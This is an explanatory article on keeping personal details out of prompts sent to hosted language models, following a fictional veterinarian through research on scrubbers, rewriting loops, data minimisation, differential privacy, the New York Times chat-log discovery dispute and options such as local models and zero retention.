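The agent tasks contained mostly email addresses and names in regular formats, which are easy to find. The trained detector also removed 20–25% of the harmless text, while the Casper-style scrubber removed 5–9%.

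The agent tasks come from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent has to finish a job, such as writing a message, without revealing certain secrets. Ma and colleagues had a language model complete 200 of the tasks. Masking with Presidio replaces a name with a placeholder such as PERSON_1, but the agent can still describe what that person did. Masking cut the share of exact identifiers in the final message from 13.7% to 2.8%, but the share of tasks in which the agent revealed a secret fell only from 38.0% to 36.5%.

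The Casper-style scrubber and the trained detector lowered the share to about 29%, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a larger agent model, the trained detector lowered the share by 18.5 points, which was significant. The benchmark's own judge model scored the results, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human readers.

Some systems restore the real values while the agent is still planning, and others wait until the last step that needs them. Ma and colleagues compared the two with the same detector. Early restoration left 51% of the protected values readable in the text the agent worked from, and late restoration left 1.6%. The agent was about equally helpful, scoring 2.15 out of 3 with early restoration and 2.26 with late. Late restoration would keep Dana's name out of the agent's searches and notes, but the booking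 plugin would still receive it.

Dana's main risk from the plugin is what the agent enters in the other fields of the booking form. The lawyer's booking system needs only a name, a number and perhaps the words "licensing matter". If the agent copies the letter into the notes field, the plugin's operator receives her name together with her treatment for alcohol dependence. A scrubber that masks names and later restores them does not prevent this.

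### Details carried over from earlier tasks

Agents also keep information from one task to the next. *PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup in which a small model on the user's device handles most of the work and sends harder questions to a hosted LLM. The device stores a user profile and a history of past tasks, and the small model can draw on both when it writes these questions. Times that a user shared to schedule a client meeting could appear in a later request for a restaurant table.

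Dana, for example, might type one line asking her assistant to find a dentist. The assistant adds her home address and insurance number to the question, and mentions that she has alcohol counselling on Tuesday evenings. A scrubber in her browser that checks only what she types would find nothing to mask. It has to check the question after the assistant has added these details, and even then it would probably leave the counselling in.

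PrivScope is a filter that sits on the device and checks each question before it leaves. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the question into separate details and keeps names, phone numbers, account numbers and payment data on the device.
2. It asks the small model which of the other details the hosted LLM needs. A detail from an earlier task may go only if the current request explicitly depends on it, and a detail that the filter cannot trace to any source stays on the device.
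3. It makes the remaining details less specific, so that an address might become a neighbourhood or a date might become a week.
4. When the hosted LLM returns a list of dentists, the device ranks them using the exact address and calendar.

Seeam and colleagues tested it on 100 synthetic requests for medical appointments and had another language model try to recover the private values from what the hosted LLM received.

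| What was sent | Profile facts exposed | Private values the attacker recovered | Requests that got a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the assistant assembled | 17.7% | 64.3% | 87% |
| The same text after Presidio | Not given | 29.3% | 73% |
| The same text after PrivScope | 0.0% | 23.1% | 82% |

The usable answers came from GPT-4o-mini, one of three hosted models tested. Presidio did fairly well against the attacker but damaged the requests, so the hosted model suggested only about a quarter of the clinics it had suggested for the original text. With PrivScope, it suggested 54% of them. PrivScope took about three seconds per request on a laptop, and Presidio took a small fraction of a second.

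Seeam and colleagues instructed a language model to include every sensitive fact word for word in the requests it wrote, so the high exposure of facts in the requests themselves is partly a result of the test design. PrivScope let through 56% of all the sensitive facts, compared with 58% for Presidio. Its clearest advantage is with facts the user had not mentioned. Without a filter, the assistant sent 5.1% of such facts from the profile and history, and PrivScope reduced this to 0.3%.

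The filter depends on the memory staying on the user's device. When a hosted model runs the whole task, it receives the context at every step, so there is no boundary between the memory and the provider. Seeam and colleagues also do not cover what the assistant later sends to the clinic's booking site.

### Chat logs in a lawsuit

People outside the service sometimes read prompts too. The largest known case is the 20 million ChatGPT conversations in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, which shows how well scrubbing works when the reader has a use for the text it removes.

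According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and conversations from Enterprise accounts, and it remains unclear how thorough the de-identification was. The size of the sample also provides some protection. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and drew the sample at random, each had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Someone with 500 stored conversations would have a 39% chance that at least one was included.

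OpenAI and the court disagreed about what de-identification achieves. In December 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to reconsider the order to hand over the logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she wrote that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and the protective order. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that Wang had called users' privacy concerns sincere and then minimised them, and that the scale of the disclosure broke the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate.

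Stein upheld the orders in January 2026, writing that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents" (quoted in ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). The safeguards he relied on did not include an estimate of how many users a reader could identify.

Within days, the dispute turned to excessive redaction. On 15 January, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and ordered the company to redo the work quickly, leaving more of the text readable, as Whitford and Rubenfeld reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (2026). The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces or replaces their articles, and news articles consist largely of names, places and dates. Masking those details protects users but also destroys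 the evidence.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence. They allege that OpenAI made about 19 billion automatic redactions in the 20 million conversations, according to a Russian summary of the motion, Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026). That is about 950 per conversation. In WildChat, users typed a median of 45 words per conversation, so OpenAI's tool must have masked a great deal of the model's own answers, unless the publishers counted each masked word or character separately. Either way, the total cannot consist only of users' names and addresses.

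The table of contents of The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) also lists a charge that the company made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. Darth Sahara reports that the publishers say this violated the court's order to preserve the logs. If they are right, some users' conversations stayed out of the lawsuit only because OpenAI did not follow the order.

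The publishers also allege that, before the lawsuit, OpenAI already had two de-identified sets of conversations, of about 10 million and about 78 million, and had searched them for copied text. These are probably the 88 million logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March, since the totals match. OpenAI says the allegations are false and the publishers' demands are an attempt to get conversations unrelated to the case.

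Users whose chats were in those sets had no reason to expect that an internal copy would become evidence. As of 2 November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on summary judgment in the case, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

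## Rewriting or withholding details instead of masking names

Dana's age, job and divorce single her out, and a scrubber that masks names leaves all three in the prompt. Software can also reword such details, drop the ones her question doesn't need, or replace them with invented values. Dana can instead leave the text unchanged and send it somewhere else.

### Guess, rewrite, repeat

Language models are good at inferring personal facts from ordinary posts, and *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses that ability to anonymize text. One model infers a fixed list of attributes from the text and outputs its reasoning. A second model uses these inferences to rewrite the passages that led to them. The first model then repeats its inference on the new version. The loop ends when it can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a set number of rounds.

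In one example, someone writes about walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The comment names no place, so a scrubber has nothing to mask, but the left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona. In another, someone says they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. A scrubber that removes only one of those statements has a detection recall of 50%, but the other statement still reveals the author's age.

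They tested the loop on the comments of 426 Reddit users, with eight attributes to hide: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4, acting as the attacker, correctly guessed 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure's scrubber. With GPT-4 also doing the cleaning, it guessed 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the text five times without seeing the loop's guesses, the attacker scored about ten points higher.

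Much of the remaining information was vague. After three rounds, the attacker could name the right city in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% for Azure, but it still got the country right in 46.1%. Some correct guesses relied on stereotypes. If rewriting removes every mention of the author's sex from a comment about shades of lipstick, the attacker will still guess that a woman wrote it.

The rewritten text also reads better than masked text. In a study by Staab and colleagues, fifty people rated samples from synthetic conversations. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the loop scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the meaning, while Azure scored 0.38 and 0.47. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. Llama 3.1 70B, which users with enough hardware can run themselves, came close to GPT-4.

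These percentages count attributes, so they don't show how many of the writers someone could identify by name. Staab and colleagues also warn that the loop does not guarantee protection against an attacker with background knowledge, such as a colleague of Dana's.

### The list of details to hide

The loop hides only the details on its list. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo et al.) tested it with four lists and counted how many people the benchmark's attacker could still re-identify.

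| Details the loop had to hide | Stated plainly | Worded oddly | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen kinds in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The fifteen and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the fifteen, picked at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's standard list | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| No cleaning | 100% | 98% | 32% |

The 2% is the best result of any method in the benchmark, but it depends on knowing exactly which details the testers planted. With Presidio's list, the loop left 56% of people exposed on plainly worded texts, compared with 41% for Presidio itself. This comparison is rough because Krčo and colleagues probably ran the loop on only 50 of their 100 profiles, judging by its figures, which are all even numbers. GPT-4.1 also did both the cleaning and the attacking, which may make the loop look better than it would against a different attacker.

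A longer list of what to remove doesn't always help a strong model. Rescriber, a tool that helps people clean their own prompts, gives small local models instructions that list the kinds of personal information to remove. With those instructions, GPT-4.1 left 45% of people exposed on the plainly worded texts, compared with 26% with Anthropic's much shorter instructions. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, left 36% exposed with the Rescriber instructions.

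The eight attributes Staab and colleagues used would work fairly well for Dana because they include her age, sex, job and marital status. But they don't cover a letter from a licensing board or a remark that her father founded the practice.

### Letting a search agent write the list

*AURA*, the system in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, builds a new list for each text. It works in these steps:

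1. A model with web access reads the text and adds to the eight attributes anything else that could identify this particular person. Another summary records the content worth keeping.
2. The guess-and-rewrite loop runs on the text. AURA compares the result with the original and treats every passage that changed as risky.
3. A model writes several alternative sets of replacements for the risky passages. The rest of the text stays word for word as it was.
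4. AURA rejects sets that are still too specific, if it can, and picks the one from which a model can guess the least. If two are equally safe, it takes the one that loses less content.

The test used the 53 interviews from Anthropic's published collection that a search agent had traced to a person or a small group. Three agents, running on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then tried to trace the cleaned versions.

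| Method | Interviews identified, of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Loop of Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the same eight attributes | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA with a list for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

AURA protected people about as well as the original loop when both used the same eight attributes, so its better privacy comes from its longer list of attributes. Replacing only the risky passages preserved about 6 percentage points more content than the loop did, although the confidence interval runs from almost nothing to 13 points. The detailed instructions for a single rewrite probably backfired because they also specified what to preserve.

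"Content" here means pairs of facts, one about who the interviewee is and one about what they said. Another language model judged whether a reader could still recover both. AURA with a list for each interview kept 96% to 98% of the facts about what people said, so most of the lost facts were about their backgrounds. That works well for research on opinions but less well for prompts, because a model advising a vet on a licensing problem needs the detail that she is a vet.

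These are also the best figures so far against search agents, well below those for false facts in the AgentDoxx test, though the interviews were different. They assume a dataset owner who can safely send the original text to a model with web access. Even in the versions of AURA that cleaned the text with open-weight Qwen models, a DeepSeek model with web search drew up the list. If Dana used AURA to hide details in a prompt from the hosted model's provider, that step would send her unedited text to another outside company.

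### The least revealing prompt that still works

Instead of asking which details are risky, a tool can ask which ones the task needs. Privacy law calls this data minimisation. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, look for the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets an equally good answer. Their search can delete, generalise or keep each sensitive item, such as a name, a place or a date:

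1. It tries deleting and then generalising each item by itself. If the answer suffers both times, the item stays in the prompt.
2. It applies the strongest change that each remaining item can bear, sends the result to the model and compares the answer with the answer to the original prompt.
3. If the new answer is worse, it relaxes one item by one step, from deleted to generalised or from generalised to kept. It tries the resulting versions in order, starting with the one that hides the most.
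4. It stops at the first version that passes.

A small model trained to judge which of two versions reveals less sets the search order, and GPT-4o judges the open-ended answers. In one example, a user wants an itinerary for Munnar and Tekkady in Kerala and has booked flights from Hyderabad to Kochi. The search deleted "Kerala", changed Munnar to "a popular hill station in South India" and replaced the two flight cities with similarly vague descriptions. It kept Tekkady and both travel dates because the model needed them, but these details also reveal where the group will be and when.

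Across 315 real chatbot messages with at least three sensitive items each, the share of items the search could hide depended on which model had to answer.

| Model that answers | Deleted | Generalised | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

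People evidently give chatbots far more detail than the chatbots need. On multiple-choice questions from medicine and law, the best models could do without at least 97% of the details, but a name in an exam question rarely affects the answer.

Zhou and colleagues asked other language models to act as attackers and guess the hidden values. On messages from the WildChat collection, the first guess at a person's name was right 90.3% of the time from the original text and never from the minimised text. For occupations, the figure fell from 85.4% to 8.0%. The attackers had no web access, and they were guessing single values, not trying to identify the author. An item that the search keeps because the task needs it could still identify the person.

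The search can't protect privacy in this form because it starts by sending the original prompt to the model to get an answer for comparison. It measures how much users could leave out. Nine models that had to choose what to reveal in a single step, without searching, mostly revealed more than necessary because they generalised details they could have deleted. Zhou and colleagues propose using the search results to train a small model that would make the choice on the user's device.

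### Dana's prompt, minimised

Dana could go through the same steps in her head. She wants help with a letter to a licensing board about her drinking. The board will not care that she is 47 or a woman, and it has no need to hear about her divorce. Without those details and her name, the prompt becomes:

> I own a large-animal veterinary practice. I've started treatment for alcohol dependence, and the state board has written to me. Help me answer.

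With the rates assumed earlier, about 3,400 other Americans fit this description, compared with 0.34 for the scrubbed prompt. The table also includes two variations.

| What Dana sends | Others who fit | κ | What the answer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scrubbed prompt | 0.34 | 0.85 | The rules of her state, which the masked county implied |
| The minimised prompt | 3,400 | 0.0003 | Her state's rules, and the divorce as part of the explanation |
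| The minimised prompt with her state added | 68 | 0.015 | The divorce as part of the explanation |
| "I hold a professional licence" in place of her job | Millions | Near 0 | Her state's rules, the divorce, and anything specific to vets |

Her state is worth adding because the model can then work from her board's rules, and if practice owners are spread evenly over the states, she is still one of about 69 people. Hiding her job would hurt the letter much more than hiding her state. A vet can order and store controlled drugs, so a board that writes about substance use will probably ask about them, and the model may not bring them up if the prompt includes only that she holds some licence. The divorce matters less, because she can add a sentence to the finished letter herself if she wants to mention that her drinking got worse while her marriage was ending.

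Minimising protects her identity only from strangers. A clerk at the board would recognise the case at once, and the provider still knows who she is if she sends the prompt from her own account. The treatment also stays in the text because the letter has to mention it.

### Invented values and noise

Some tasks need a value to be present but don't depend on what it is. A translator has to know that a sentence contains a name, but any name will do. Other tasks need only an approximate value. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026) handles the first case by encrypting names, phone numbers and card numbers so that each still looks like a name or number of the same type, and the second by adding random noise to ages, salaries and other amounts. In the paper's example, a prompt says that Adam earns $80,000 and Bob $60,000 and asks who earns more. The model receives a version in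 which Jane earns $82,744 and Will $58,634. It answers "Jane", and the user's device turns that back into "Adam".

The noise comes with a guarantee from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the input. For any two possible values x and x′, and any output y:

P(x becomes y) ≤ e^(ε × |x − x′|) × P(x′ becomes y)

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. Suppose ε is 1 and Dana's age is 47. An age of 47 is at most 2.7 times as likely as 48 to be replaced with 49, so a reader cannot reliably tell her from someone a year older. For someone ten years older, the limit on this ratio is about 22,000, so the reader may learn that Dana is not 57. Outputs near the true value are the most likely. With these settings, the method would leave her age unchanged about 24% of the time and move it by at most five years about 94% of the time. If the reader treated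 those eleven ages as equally likely, κ for the scrubbed prompt would drop from 0.85 to about 0.26.

All the noisy numbers in a prompt share one budget. If Dana's prompt contained five, each would get an ε of 0.2, and her noisy age would be within five years of her real age only about 42% of the time. Adding noise separately to related numbers, such as a monthly and an annual salary, would make them inconsistent, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add noise to only one and calculate the other from it.

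They also state a guarantee for the whole system, based on a game in which an adversary picks two similar prompts, sees one of them cleaned, and guesses which it was. The adversary's advantage ranges from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for certainty. The 2025 version of the paper gives an upper limit of e raised to a positive power, which is always more than 1, so the formula as printed does not limit the advantage at all, and the useful guarantee is the one for each single number.

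The method preserves usefulness well on tasks that suit it. Translations were almost as good as those of the original text, and the model answered every document-lookup question correctly. For questions about long texts, its answers had a similarity of 0.934 to those it gave without protection. This was somewhat better than *PAPILLON*, which uses a local language model to rewrite requests before sending them to the hosted one and has no formal privacy guarantee.

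Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do not aim to protect context, so their system would send Dana's job, divorce and treatment unchanged. Each user also has one permanent key, so the scheme as described would replace "Dana Whitlow" with the same false name in every conversation, and a provider could use that name to link the conversations. *Veil-Then-Reveal* avoids this by changing the key each session.

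*SurrogateShield* replaces private details with random stand-ins and keeps the originals in an encrypted file on the device. On 1,123 synthetic prompts, the versions with stand-ins scored 94.85% for similarity to the originals, against 81.59% for versions with Presidio's placeholders. The score compares prompts, not answers, and replacing one state with another can barely change a sentence yet make the legal advice wrong. In a test where Claude Haiku tried to recover 196 hidden values, it recovered none from the stand-ins and three from the placeholders, too small a difference to mean much. It had little chance with the stand-ins because the software generated them without reference to the originals. The paper acknowledges that the method won't protect a user who writes that they are the only radiologist at a particular hospital.

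SurrogateShield makes an exception when someone wants something nearby. If they ask for pharmacies near an address, it changes the house number by two to eight and keeps the street. For sensitive subjects such as rehabilitation or domestic violence, it replaces the whole address. If Dana gave her address and asked for a nearby rehabilitation clinic, she would get suggestions near an invented address, which protects her but doesn't answer her question.

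### Noise on every word

Some methods apply differential privacy to a whole text. In the strictest form, the probability of any given output can differ by at most a factor of e^ε between any two inputs, however far apart they are. If ε is small, Dana's prompt and a request for a soup recipe must produce the same output with similar probability, so the output can hardly depend on what she asked. Most methods therefore give the guarantee for one word at a time, and the ε values add up. Dana's scrubbed prompt has 36 words, so an ε of 10 per word gives 360 for the prompt, which guarantees almost nothing about the text as a whole.

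*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* also ran a word-by-word method, DP-MLM, on the 53 interviews. At an ε of 10, the agents identified nobody, but none of the measured content survived. At 100, they could identify up to 13 people. At 140, they identified between 4 and 10, compared with 10 to 12 after the Staab loop, but less of the content survived (59.3% against 66.3%).

Word-level noise can also miss identifiers that a simple scrubber catches. Krčo and colleagues tested another word-level method, TEM, on texts that stated direct identifiers plainly. It left 33% of people exposed when the text contained one identifier and 94% when it contained five. Each word can come out unchanged, so a phone number may survive intact. Word noise also hides a text's subject poorly, which fits the earlier finding that a provider could still link coding conversations with noise added to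 their users' accounts.

### When the task needs the identifying detail

Every method so far works best when the task doesn't depend on the identifying details. Hu, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, consider a case where it does. Their example is a 67-year-old who had a stent fitted three months ago in the cardiology department of a named hospital, takes aspirin daily, and wants advice about exercise. The prompt can omit the hospital's name, but a doctor would want to know everything else, and together those details might identify the patient.

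They state the limit as an inequality. Let X be the original prompt, S its sensitive details, T the information that the task needs and D the cleaned text. I(A; B) stands for how much A reveals about B. Then:

I(D; T) ≤ I(D; S) + I(X; T | S)

The left side is how much useful information the cleaned text can contain. The last term is the useful information unrelated to the sensitive details. If that term is zero, the cleaned text must reveal at least one bit about the sensitive details for every bit of useful information it contains, and better software cannot change that.

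Hu and colleagues built DR-SL, which looks for a version of each prompt that is both safe and useful, and sends the prompt to a human reviewer if it finds none. A local model generalises the sensitive details, tries to guess them from the result, and checks that the text still has enough information to answer questions about the task. String matching then deletes any remaining original values, and a strong outside model makes a final attempt to extract the sensitive details.

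On 160 synthetic prompts in which the task needed every quasi-identifier, the first stage had a usefulness score of about 0.97. But 159 of the cleaned prompts still contained some original values, and outside models extracted more than 40% of the sensitive details. When string matching removed the remaining values, the outside models extracted nothing, but the usefulness score fell to 0 because it required exact values.

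A more lenient measure is whether the cleaned text would still lead to essentially the same advice. The original prompt scores 1 on this measure, while generalised details scored 0.431, placeholders 0.228 and random values of the same type 0.188. Two people who rated 40 of the prompts ranked the methods that gave real protection in roughly the same order, although both had helped write the paper. Generalising a detail, such as changing "67" to "in his sixties", therefore preserves about twice as much of the answer as a placeholder does, but still loses more than half.

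On another 120 prompts, the task needed about 40% of the sensitive details, which is probably closer to ordinary use. With generalised details, 67.5% of these prompts passed both the privacy test and the usefulness test, including all the banking prompts but only 47% of the medical ones. The pass mark for usefulness was 0.5, the score for advice that survives only in part. Raising it to 0.6 lowers the overall share to 46.7%. Passing the privacy test meant only that the outside models could not recover the listed values, and nobody tried to find the (fictional) patients.

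Simple masking breaks some tasks. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a request for all bank accounts that hold more than $2,000, which no model can answer if a scrubber has masked the balances. Dana could face a harder problem when she pastes in the board's letter. If it accuses her of a mistake during surgery on a particular racehorse, she needs help with that accusation, but a local newspaper may have reported it, so the details could identify her.

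### Changing where the prompt goes

If the task needs the identifying details, Dana can keep them in the text and limit who receives it. She has four main options, all of which require her to trust someone.

A **local model** runs on her own computer, so no provider receives her prompts. Her privacy depends on the security of her machine. The strongest models need far more memory than a laptop has, so she may get a weaker answer. If the model can search the web or call a plugin, its queries leave the computer and may contain the same details.

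With **confidential computing**, the model runs inside a protected part of the server's processor, which encrypts its memory so that the server's operator cannot read it. Before sending anything, Dana's device checks a signed statement of which software the server is running. This can shut out the provider's staff and the company that owns the data centre, but Dana still has to trust the chip maker and the software, which could be written to keep a copy of the prompt. Cryptographic methods can also compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, which removes the need to trust the hardware, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cite more than 16 minutes for one run of BERT, a language model tiny by today's standards.

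An **unlinkable proxy** forwards a prompt to the provider without the user's account details. A good design separates payment from use, so that even the proxy can't match a purchase of credit with a later prompt. The provider still reads the text and may be able to match its topic to Dana's older conversations, as the tests on PromptAnonBench showed. If the proxy can read the text too, one more company sees what she wrote. Encrypting the prompt so that only the provider can open it prevents this, as long as the two companies don't share what they know.

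Under **zero retention**, the provider promises to delete the prompt as soon as it has answered. The provider can still read the prompt while processing it, and an outsider cannot easily check that the deletion happened. But once the prompt is deleted, there is no record for anyone to read later, such as a hacker, an engineer searching old logs or a lawyer with a court order.

| Remedy | Shuts out | Dana still has to trust |
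|---|---|---|
| Local model | The provider and anyone who could get its records | Her own computer, and any service the model calls |
| Confidential computing | The provider's staff and the data centre | The chip maker and the software on the server |
| Unlinkable proxy | Anyone who would look up the account behind a prompt | The proxy, and a provider that does not match topics |
| Zero retention | Later readers of stored prompts | The provider's promise to delete |

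These options work well with a minimised prompt. If Dana sends the shorter version through a proxy to a provider that deletes it, someone could read it only before it was deleted, and its details would also fit 3,400 other people. A plugin that needs her name to make a booking would still receive it.
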